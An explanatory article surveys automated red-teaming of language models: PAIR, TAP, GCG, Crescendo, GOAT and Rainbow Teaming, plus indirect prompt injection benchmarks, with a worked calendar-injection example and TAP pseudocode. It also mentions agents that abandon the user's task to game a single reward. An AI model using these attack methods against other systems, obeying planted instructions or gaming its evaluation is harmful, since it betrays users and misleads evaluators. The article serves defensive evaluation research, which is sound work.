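# Automated red-teaming with self-evolving attacker agents: what they search over and how they learn from feedback

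## How an automated red-teamer works

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone malicious does. Developers of language models borrowed the term from military and computer-security exercises, and use it to mean searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, such as by insulting a user, explaining something its developer has forbidden, leaking private data, or taking an action nobody asked for. Many people do this by hand, but skilled testers are expensive and a model accepts far more inputs than any team could type.

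In automated red-teaming, a second AI system searches for attacks. The attacker, a model or program, writes an attempt, and the target, the model or agent under test, responds. (An agent is a language model that can also act through tools, for instance by reading email or changing a calendar.) A third component then scores the result. It may be a judge, another language model that reads what happened and grades it, or a checker, an ordinary program that looks for a concrete effect such as a sent message. An attacker is called self-evolving if it uses something from earlier attempts in later ones. Such attackers differ mainly in what they are allowed to change and what they learn from each result.

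### The first version

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, laid out the basic arrangement. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, graded the replies. The attacker wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

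At this stage the attacker didn't learn from its results, so the team tried several ways to make it learn. They put five earlier questions into its prompt as examples, favouring those that had provoked the worst replies. They fine-tuned it on the questions that had worked. They also trained it by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for higher classifier scores. In its most aggressive setting, reinforcement learning pushed the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to draw offensive replies. Researchers use the term mode collapse when an attacker settles on a few tricks and keeps rewording them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in two leading attackers four years later.

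Perez and colleagues also compared their attackers' questions with ones written by paid human adversaries. The human questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% for the untrained one. The team took this difference as a sign that manual and automated testing concentrate on different failures and so complement each other. Both the people and the automated attackers drew offensive replies with both offensive and inoffensive questions.

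The 2022 percentages are out of date because Gopher is several generations old and much of the current work tests agents with tools instead of chatbots in casual conversation. The standard setup still has a separate attacker, target and scorer.

### One scenario, step by step

A scenario is one test case, usually a user's task paired with an attacker's goal. Suppose a user asks an email agent for a summary of today's messages. One message comes from a stranger, and the attacker writes its text. The attacker's goal is to make the agent add a lunch appointment to the user's calendar. Researchers like harmless goals like this because they test the same weakness as a bank transfer would. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence against planted instructions, includes adding a calendar event among its fourteen test actions.

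In the first round, the attacker writes a message that plainly asks for the appointment. The target reads everything in the inbox and returns a summary, which mentions that a stranger proposed lunch. The checker compares the calendar before and after the run, finds no new entry and returns a zero. A judge reads the same run and reports that the target treated the request as something to summarise. The attacker receives both results, and in the second round it presents adding the appointment as a step required for the summary. The target adds the entry and then writes the summary, and the checker returns a one. Depending on the design, the attacker then stops, stores the message for reuse, or moves to the next scenario having learned a little about what works.

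*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes the attack process as a four-step loop: propose candidates, score them, select the promising ones, and update whatever produces the next batch. The paper fits attackers ranging from gradient methods to human volunteers into this loop, and argues that nobody should call a defence robust if any of these attackers defeats it.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) has a compact version of the update:

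$$x_{k+1} = A(q, x_k, c_k, H_k)$$

Here $A$ is the attacker, $q$ the task, $x_k$ the attempt that just failed, $c_k$ a written criticism of it and $H_k$ the history of earlier attempts. The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of attempts, $K$. The attacker needs $H_k$ because it might otherwise repeat an older failure, and $c_k$ because it would otherwise have to guess why the latest attempt failed. Most methods in this field differ in what they put inside the brackets and in whether $A$ itself ever changes.

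### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and disguises a request that the model should refuse until the model complies. In the calendar scenario, the user is innocent and a third party wrote the message. This is indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and gave the first demonstrations. It showed that an attacker could leave instructions where an application would later fetch them, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In one case, the chatbot in a browser's sidebar read text on a web page that was invisible to a human reader.

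Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page it fetches as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. This was true of the GPT-4 systems of 2023, and developers have not fixed it since. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams and calls a complete solution unlikely.

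The two attacks also demand different behaviour from the target. To show this, He and colleagues ask two yes-or-no questions about each run: did the agent finish the user's task, and did it carry out the attacker's? In a jailbreak, the user's task is harmful, so the agent can simply refuse. In an injection, the user's task is legitimate, and the planted text sits among material the agent has to read to complete it. If the email agent stops at the first suspicious message, it protects the calendar, but the user gets no summary, and anyone who knows the user's address can disable the assistant by sending such a message. The agent should instead read the stranger's message, ignore its request and finish the user's task.

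This is harder to train than refusal. He et al. warn that an agent which gets a single reward for a whole run may learn to abandon the task whenever its data looks odd, because that lowers the attacker's success rate. Such an agent would get a perfect score on an evaluation that counted only calendar entries, so a careful evaluation also measures whether the agent completes the user's task.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Against Agent* that a jailbreak strategy depends mostly on the harmful objective, whereas an injection has to suit both the user's task and the attacker's. For example, an injection that gets an agent to add a calendar appointment while it writes a summary may fail when the user has asked it to book a train.

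### What the attacker gets to see

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge beyond what it can learn by sending queries, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. When the target is an agent, a black-box attacker sees only what it sent and the final response. Grey-box access is then usefully defined as also seeing the intermediate steps, such as which tools the target called and what they returned. A white-box attacker can look inside the model.

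Papers don't apply these labels consistently. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) calls its attacker black-box because it has no access to the target's weights or system prompt. But after every attempt the attacker receives a transcript of the run, including all tool calls and outputs, which is grey-box access by the definition above. Wang and colleagues give their system, PIMiner, the same kind of access during training and call it grey-box. They argue that this is realistic because the code of many commercial agents is public, so an attacker could rebuild one and watch it work. At test time, PIMiner receives only the final output and whether the attack succeeded. It is therefore safer to compare attackers by the information they receive than by their labels.

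An attacker's access to the target limits the feedback it can get. The sparsest feedback is a single bit indicating success or failure. This bit is hard to dispute when it comes from a checker, but it is uninformative early on. If the first fifty attempts all fail, the attacker can't tell which came closest.

A judge can give a graded score for how far the target went towards the goal, so that the attacker can build on a near miss. The score can also come from a defence. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen text for injections, they passed the filter's confidence back to the attacker. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system whose scorer can be swapped, with a judge for some objectives and a fixed rule or a small classifier for others. Judges make mistakes, and an attacker that optimises against a judge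 may learn to exploit those mistakes.

A written diagnosis gives the attacker even more information, because it can explain why an attempt failed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* generates the criticism inside the target's own session, which still contains the evidence of what happened, and passes only the criticism to the attacker. PIMiner's attacker writes its own analysis after each failure. *Proteus* (2026), an attacker for the add-on "skills" that people install in agents, uses structured findings about earlier rounds. According to its description, these findings allow a kind of learning across rounds that a single number cannot support. That seems too strong as a general claim, because reinforcement learning does improve attackers using a single number, given enough attempts. The claim is more plausible for an attacker with fixed weights, which can learn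 only through its prompt.

A full trace of the target's actions and reasoning gives the attacker even more feedback. OpenAI trained an attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas and let it test each candidate injection in a simulator, which returned this trace, before committing to one. OpenAI does not show the target's reasoning to outside users, and it counts on this advantage over external attackers to find attacks first.

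Gradients, which require white-box access to the model, are in principle the most informative feedback. They indicate, for each position in the attack text, which direction of change would make the desired output more likely. They are hard to use because text comes in discrete tokens, so the attacker has to round each direction to a real token, and small changes in wording have erratic effects. Gradient attacks also take many queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, the best-known gradient attack (2023), uses 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each). They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend working on the text directly. Agents add another obstacle, according to He and colleagues, because a run alternates between generating text and calling tools, and gradients can't be computed through a tool call.

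### What lasts from one attempt to the next

Feedback is useful only if something stores it. Attackers can be ordered by what stores the feedback, starting with the one that keeps the least.

1. One candidate. PAIR (2023) has a language model rewrite a prompt over and over in the light of the target's last response. TAP (2023) grows a tree of rewrites and cuts off the weak branches. Both start again from nothing with each new scenario.
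2. An archive. The attacker holds many attempts at once, often in a grid that keeps the best one found for each combination of chosen features, and derives new attempts from them. A genetic search that Nasr and colleagues used works this way.
3. Written notes. PIMiner keeps a library of strategy files in ordinary language. Each file records which targets and tasks a strategy suits, examples of its use and the conditions under which it fails. Before a new scenario, a router picks the few files that look relevant.
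4. The attacker's weights. Reinforcement learning alters the model that writes the attacks. The lessons then take up no room in its prompt, but nobody can read them there either.
5. The attacker's own program. In *AutoRISE* (2026) an agent edits the code that generates attacks, and can change how the code chooses a method for a given target or divides its budget between categories. It keeps research notes on the side.

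A system may store what it learns in several of these places. PIMiner keeps a record of its attempts on the current scenario, a digest of earlier scenarios with the same target, and the long-term library. The team at DeepMind had already tried more than one of these places in 2022. Their example-based attacker drew on a pool of past successes, and their trained attackers learned by changing their own weights.

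The list is ordered by how much of the attacker can change, and attackers further down are not necessarily stronger. Wang and colleagues argue that search methods such as PAIR and TAP perform worse than trained attackers because they discard what they learn after every scenario. But they also say that training by reinforcement learning often takes tens of thousands of queries to the target, and that the resulting attacker may do poorly against a different model. A thorough tree or genetic search needs no training beforehand but can take hundreds of runs for a single scenario. PIMiner needs about ten once it has its library.

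The attacker searches over whatever text it is allowed to change, which may be the user's prompt, a web page or tool output, an entry in an agent's memory, or a message that one agent sends to another. In most cases the same loop will run on any of them. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* uses one algorithm for both direct misuse and injection, changing only whether $x_k$ stands for a user's instruction or for content in an outside source. Nasr and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning attacker against defences for both jailbreaks and injections. In work by He and colleagues, TAP, which began as a jailbreak method, writes the planted text.

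*AutoRISE* presents its contribution as a change of search space, from prompts to strategy code. It seems clearer to separate what reaches the target, which is still a prompt, from what persists and improves, which is the code. The separation isn't perfect, though. Notes about jailbreaks may help little with injections, for the reason Wang and colleagues give, and a checker can verify a calendar entry much more easily than it can decide whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

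### Three sets of scenarios

Most work on injections takes its scenarios from a few shared benchmarks, whose definitions of a successful attack differ.

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, combined 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Thirty instructions would cause direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 32 would steal data. The benchmark simulates only part of each task. It assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives it a prepared response containing the attacker's instruction, and checks what the agent does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the next action is the harmful tool call. A data-theft attack succeeds if the agent fetches the data and then sends it to the attacker, with GPT-4 simulating the tool response between those steps. The main success rate excludes malformed outputs, because an agent that produces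 gibberish has neither resisted nor obeyed the instruction.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, instead built four working environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, each with data that the agent's tools can read and change. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900. The agent has to plan and carry out the whole task. Afterwards, one program inspects the environment to check whether the user's task was completed, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the target might hijack the judge too.

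Their results also show why wording is worth searching over. Against GPT-4o, with the same goals, one fixed template succeeded in 3.7% of cases and another in 57.7%. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since trained models against such templates, so a low score on them is now weak evidence that a model is robust. Nasr and colleagues tested a model that its developers had hardened against injections. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on that model was 2%, but an attacker that adapted reached 96%.

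*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of the three, Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena), which grew out of a public competition in which people wrote the attacks. Its 41 scenarios cover agents that use tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). Each scenario begins mid-conversation and has one fixed place for the attacker's text. The attacker can read the conversation so far and knows exactly which action it has to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than a real attacker would usually know. A checker looks for the harmful action. In most scenarios, a judge then rates the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria that always include concealment. The attack has to score above 7 on each, so it fails if the answer reveals the harmful action,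 even though the agent carried it out.

Each of these tests would judge the lunch appointment differently. InjecAgent would record a success only if the agent created the entry immediately after reading the email. AgentDojo would check the calendar at the end of the run, and according to *Render Before Reading*, the entry would need the right details. That study's own test is looser and counts any use of the calendar tool as a success. If the agent adds the appointment and then mentions it in the summary, the attack succeeds under AgentDojo's security check but fails under the rules of most IPI Arena scenarios.

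## Rewriting one prompt until it works: PAIR and TAP

Before PAIR, the leading automated jailbreak was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a string of tokens to a request and improves it one token at a time. It tries to maximise the probability that the target begins its response by agreeing, because a model that does so usually goes on to comply. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for every position in the string, tries a random sample of them on the model, and keeps the best. It drew harmful behaviour from Vicuna, a small open model, for 99 of 100 requests. Strings developed on open models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, up to 84% of the time. But GCG needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the target,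 and its strings are mostly gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text can catch them. PAIR writes ordinary sentences and needs only the target's responses.

### PAIR, step by step

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used a second language model to improve the prompt. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has told a chatbot never to write limericks, and the attacker's goal is to make it write one.

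The attacker starts with a long set of instructions that state the goal, explain that the target will resist, and recommend one of three approaches: role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority. They also include a few example prompts, with reasons each might work. Each time, the attacker has to return a new prompt and a short assessment of how it improves on the last one.

The program sends the prompt to the target as the first message of a new conversation, so the target never sees the earlier attempts and they don't count against the attacker. A judge reads the prompt and the response and scores the attempt 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. After a 0, the program adds the prompt, response and score to the attacker's own conversation, and the attacker writes another prompt. If the target declined because of its rules on poetry, for instance, the next prompt might ask it to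 play a pub entertainer.

In the earlier update formula, this conversation is $H_k$, and the attacker writes its own criticism $c_k$. The conversation is also PAIR's only memory, since the attacker's weights never change, and PAIR discards it when the search ends.

Each conversation like this is a stream. PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel, each for at most $K$ rounds, so it calls the target at most $N \times K$ times. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of three rounds, or at most 90 calls. They chose many short streams because most of their jailbreaks came in the first or second round. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck in a loop and results got worse.

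### TAP turns the stream into a tree

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) changes PAIR in two ways. The attacker writes several rewrites of each prompt instead of one (branching), and the program discards the unpromising ones (pruning). The size of the search depends on the branching factor $b$ (the number of rewrites per prompt), the width $w$ (the number of prompts kept after each round), and the depth $d$ (the number of rounds).

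```
TAP(goal, b, w, d):
    leaves = [one empty history]
    repeat d times:
        candidates = []
        for each leaf in leaves:
            attacker writes b new prompts from the leaf's history
            add each to candidates with its own copy of that history
        remove candidates that no longer ask for the goal   # first pruning
        for each remaining candidate:
            response = target(prompt)                       # one target call
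            score = judge(goal, response)                   # from 1 to 10
            if score is 10: return prompt
            add prompt, response and score to its history
        leaves = the w highest-scoring candidates           # second pruning
    return failure
```

TAP first prunes prompts before sending them to the target, because attackers often drift from the goal and a prompt that has drifted can't succeed even if the target complies. It prunes again using the judge's scores, so it needs a graded score, while PAIR can work with a yes or no. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the procedure as a beam search, which extends several candidates at once and keeps the best few.

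Take a small tree with $b=2$, $w=2$ and $d=3$, and the limerick as the goal. In the first round the attacker writes two prompts, and the program sends both to the target. Both fail and both survive. In the second round the attacker writes four prompts, but one of them now asks for a haiku, which nobody has forbidden. The judge removes it, so the target gets three calls, and the two best prompts survive. In the third round the attacker writes four prompts that all stay on topic, for four more calls. That makes nine target calls, one below the maximum of ten given by

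$$b\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\min(b^i,\,w).$$

Without the second pruning, the tree would double every round, and a ten-round search could make 2,046 calls to the target. The nine target calls also required ten calls to the attacker and nineteen to the judge, which checks each candidate's topic and then scores each response. Published query counts usually leave out the attacker and judge calls.

Mehrotra and colleagues used $b=4$, $w=10$ and $d=10$, which allows up to 340 target calls. They averaged fewer than 30 calls for most targets because TAP stops at the first success.

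### The original experiments

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a shared test set. The open model Mixtral was the attacker, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, was the judge. PAIR broke Vicuna on 88% of the requests, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. It succeeded far less often against models with heavier safety training, with 4% on Llama 2, 3% on Claude 1 and 0% on Claude 2. A success against GPT-4 took 24 calls on average.

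Readable prompts also got past a filter for improbable text. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Both methods searched for their attacks against the undefended model, so this was an easy test for the filter.

A more capable attacker model was not always better. GPT-3.5 succeeded only 69% of the time against Vicuna, behind both Mixtral and Vicuna itself (78%). Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a weaker attacker. In a separate run, removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions lowered success from 93% to 76%, and removing the written assessment lowered it to 87%. Role-play alone found 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for the three approaches together.

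Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR using the same attacker (Vicuna), judge (GPT-4) and 50 harmful requests for both. They counted a success only when the judge gave a score of 10 out of 10.

| Target (2023–24) | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean target calls | TAP: success | TAP: mean target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
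| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on every target, usually with fewer calls, but the size of its lead is less certain. On GPT-4 Turbo it led by 40 points according to the GPT-4 judge, but by 18 points when people labelled the responses. PAIR's figures in this comparison can't be compared directly with those in its own paper, because the requests and judges differ, and because Chao and colleagues averaged query counts over successful searches only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failures.

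To find out which of TAP's changes mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed each one in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though this version could start over up to 40 times per request and so made more calls than full TAP (33 against 22.5 on average). Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of calls rose to 55. They attribute this drop in success to off-topic prompts, which can take up all ten surviving places and push out the useful ones.

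On 50 requests, the difference between 84% and 72% is six requests, which could partly be luck. The effect of branching is three times as large and much less likely to be luck. The ablation labelled "no pruning" still pruned by score, so it doesn't measure how much that step contributes.

### The same methods on newer models

The targets in these experiments are now obsolete, but PAIR and TAP are still standard tests, and results vary widely between current models. *aiXamine* (2026) gives models higher scores for resisting more attacks. Under PAIR, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. All five scored above 94 against a set of older, fixed jailbreaks. So some developers had defended against the known prompts but not against an attacker that rewrites them.

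Franco (2026) ran a much larger test in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, using 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of them against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. PAIR reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8, over a smaller set of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, classified the response as harmful.

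These rates are far below the 60% that TAP achieved on Claude 3 Opus, and better safety training probably explains much of the difference. But Franco also used much smaller trees, with at most 24 target calls by the formula above, and judged the results more strictly. The slightly worse result for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, is also hard to compare with the other two because Franco used a newer attacker model against it.

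### Searching over a conversation

PAIR and TAP search for a single message that works by itself. People who jailbreak chatbots by hand often use several messages, and two methods from 2024 automated this. These two methods search over a whole conversation, and the target's context includes its earlier exchanges with the attacker.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) called their version Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a harmless question related to the goal and escalates gradually, building each message on the target's last response. To get the limerick without making the full forbidden request in any one message, it might ask about the history of comic verse, then about the five-line form, and then for an example of what the target has just described.

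Russinovich and colleagues measured how much the earlier messages contribute, using a three-message sequence meant to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the response would open by agreeing. The second message had a 36% chance by itself and a 99.99% chance after the first. The third had a 99.9% chance after both of the others, but 17% after only the second. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1%, so the target's own text apparently accounted for much of the effect.

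The automated version works as follows:

1. The attacker, GPT-4 in the original tests, writes the next question and a summary of the target's last response.
2. The target responds, with the conversation so far in view.
3. One judge checks whether the target refused. If it did, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's notes, marked as refused. The attacker may retry in this way ten times.
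4. If the target responded, another judge estimates how much of the goal the response achieves, and a further judge reviews that verdict. The attacker receives the result and continues, for up to ten rounds.

Step 3 makes this a search with backtracking, since the attacker can undo a bad move and the target keeps no trace of it. A person can do the same in many chat products by editing an earlier message. On the 50 requests that Mehrotra and colleagues also used, an average run of Crescendo succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 40% for PAIR. Over ten runs, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 98% of the requests and PAIR on 76%. The gap was wider on Gemini Pro, where an average run succeeded 83% of the time with Crescendo and 33% with PAIR.

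In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker descriptions of seven known techniques instead of a single plan. For example, it can set up a fictional scenario or bury the request among harmless ones. Before each message, the attacker writes an observation about the last response, a thought about progress towards the goal, and a strategy, which may combine several techniques. The attacker interprets the target's responses itself, and a judge is used only after the conversation ends. Pavlova and colleagues say that GOAT therefore needs a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. GOAT can't undo a message, so after a refusal it has to try to persuade the target within the same conversation.

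In conversations limited to five turns, GOAT got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 97% of the JailbreakBench requests at least once in ten tries, and GPT-4 Turbo with 88%. It beat a re-implementation of Crescendo on every target. The five-turn limit favours GOAT, because Crescendo escalates slowly and its original tests allowed ten rounds. Both methods' success rates are for 2024 models. The 2026 tests by Franco and in *aiXamine* used single prompts, so they don't show how well current models resist gradual escalation.

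### Moving TAP to planted text

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted TAP and GCG to indirect prompt injection. They left out PAIR because they considered it the same kind of attack as TAP. Their test set paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments, for a total of 80 pairs.

The tree search carried over with a few changes. The attacker now writes text for an email or a file, and its instructions list injection techniques instead of jailbreak techniques. Its feedback includes the agent's tool calls as well as the agent's response and the judge's score. Hofer and colleagues dropped the off-topic check, which had been very useful for jailbreaks, because they found it ineffective for injections, though they don't explain why it was.

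With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP's injections succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.5% of the time against GPT-5. GCG succeeded 23% of the time against Qwen3-4B, even though it could use the model's gradients. In a further test on two of the environments, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradients (roughly 33% success with random choice and 25% with gradients). So the gradients contributed little, and searching in plain language does seem to have an advantage. GCG's strings also failed almost completely when Hofer and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.

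Different attacks worked on the two targets. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that simply claimed authority and told it to drop the user's task, and TAP found such text on its first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored text of this kind. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of the document it was reading, or presented the attacker's action as something the user's task required. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which made many attacks fail because the planted text can't reply.

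The attacker's safety training caused trouble again. As the attacker, GPT-5-mini initially returned nothing usable in 37% of the searches that had found no working injection. Sometimes it wrote a correctly formatted injection that included a warning to the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues reduced the empty results to 2% by presenting the task as a defensive security assessment. The judge was a bigger weakness, since about half of the attempts on Qwen3-4B that it marked as successful failed AgentDojo's own check.

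They also searched for universal injections, wrapper text meant to work with any attacker goal and any user task. Attacker strength mattered far more in this search. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised success on Qwen3-4B from 37% to 45% when TAP searched separately for each pair of goal and task, but from 11% to 45% for universal injections.

### Starting again from nothing

These methods carry nothing over between scenarios, so TAP begins its fiftieth request with the same instructions it had for its first. Wang and colleagues designed PIMiner's strategy library to remedy this. What TAP learned on one task was evidently useful on others. Against GPT-5, the universal injections had nearly the same average success rate as separate searches, but over four searches they broke about 30% of the pairs at least once, compared with 14% for the separate searches. However, they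 failed completely in the travel environment, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search.

Within a scenario, most of the gains from rewriting come very early. Chao and colleagues saw this in 2023, and Franco saw it again in 2026, when most successes came within the first one or two refinements. This is partly a selection effect, because the easy requests succeed early and only the hard ones reach the later rounds. But on Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for TAP, so TAP's scoring and branching added only about one percentage point against that model.

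One likely reason is that the attacker's history consists mostly of its own earlier prompts, and a language model tends to continue in the style of its input. Mehrotra and colleagues found that an attacker that had gone off topic once was more likely to do so again. Similarly, an attacker that opens with role-play probably keeps using it.

Hofer and colleagues suggest using computation for varied restarts instead of deeper searches. Restarting doesn't produce that variety by itself. Mehrotra and colleagues noticed that PAIR's parallel streams often opened with nearly identical strategies because every stream began from the same history, and a version of TAP without branching did poorly despite 40 restarts. TAP's branches spread the search out somewhat, but its second pruning uses only scores. The ten prompts it keeps can therefore all be versions of one idea, while a different idea that scored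 slightly lower is permanently discarded. An archive avoids this by reserving places for different kinds of attack.

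## Collecting many different attacks: Rainbow Teaming and its descendants

The archive idea comes from quality-diversity search, which aims for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites, for problems such as robot design.

An ordinary search for a fast robot returns one robot. With MAP-Elites, the designer first chooses some features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each cell. It starts with a few random designs and then repeats three steps:

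1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its design (a mutation).
2. Measure the new design's speed, height and weight.
3. Find the cell where it belongs. If the cell is empty, or the new design is faster than the one there, store the new design. Otherwise discard it.

### A small archive by hand

Suppose a developer has told a chatbot never to write poetry. The attacker's archive has a row for each of three forms of poem and a column for each of three styles of attack. A judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by how much of a poem the chatbot wrote. The archive starts with a role-play prompt for a limerick, which scored 0.6, and a slang prompt for a haiku, which scored 0.3.

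| Update | Parent | New prompt | New score | Score already in that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limerick, role play (0.6) | Sonnet, role play | 0.1 | Empty | Stored |
| 2 | Haiku, slang (0.3) | Limerick, role play | 0.5 | 0.6 | Discarded |
| 3 | Sonnet, role play (0.1) | Sonnet, hypothetical | 0.7 | Empty | Stored |
| 4 | Sonnet, hypothetical (0.7) | Haiku, slang | 0.8 | 0.3 | Replaces the old prompt |

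After four updates the archive looks like this:

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 0.6 | Empty | Empty |
| Haiku | Empty | 0.8 | Empty |
| Sonnet | 0.1 | Empty | 0.7 |

The first new prompt was nearly useless, since the chatbot declined and only mentioned that sonnets have fourteen lines. The algorithm kept it because its cell was empty. Two updates later it became the parent of a much better sonnet prompt, which led to the best haiku prompt. A search that kept only the two highest scores, as a small TAP tree does, would have dropped it immediately. Mouret and Clune list this as one of the algorithm's advantages, since the best route to a solution for one cell may start from a distant cell.

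Five cells are still empty. For each one, either no prompt of that kind works or the search hasn't found one yet, and the archive doesn't show which.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks. Their archive has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and uncommon dialects, so it holds up to 100 prompts. Llama 2 70B served as both the attacker and the judge. Each iteration works as follows:

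1. The program draws a parent prompt at random and picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts score poorly.
2. The attacker rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style. Both instructions include examples, which the team wrote by hand for each style. It has kept the instructions private to prevent misuse.
3. The program compares the wording of the new prompt with its parent's, using BLEU, a measure of overlap from machine translation. It discards the new prompt if the score is 0.6 or higher, which happened to about 24% of them.
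4. The target responds to the new prompt. The judge compares this response with the one that the destination's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the more harmful response gets the cell.

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before generating a prompt for it, whereas MAP-Elites assigns each new design to a cell after creating it. Choosing the cell first steers the search towards weak areas and removes the need for a classifier to sort prompts.

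The judge compares two responses without their prompts. It votes several times with the order swapped, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it the search can't recognise a better one. They tested this by replacing the judge with a score, the probability of "unsafe" from the classifier Llama Guard. The search then overfitted to Llama Guard. The archive did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, and it almost stopped changing once the scores reached their ceiling.

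After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archive's prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, according to GPT-4's classifications. These percentages count only the prompts that survived in the archive, not every attempt. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run wrote at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells.

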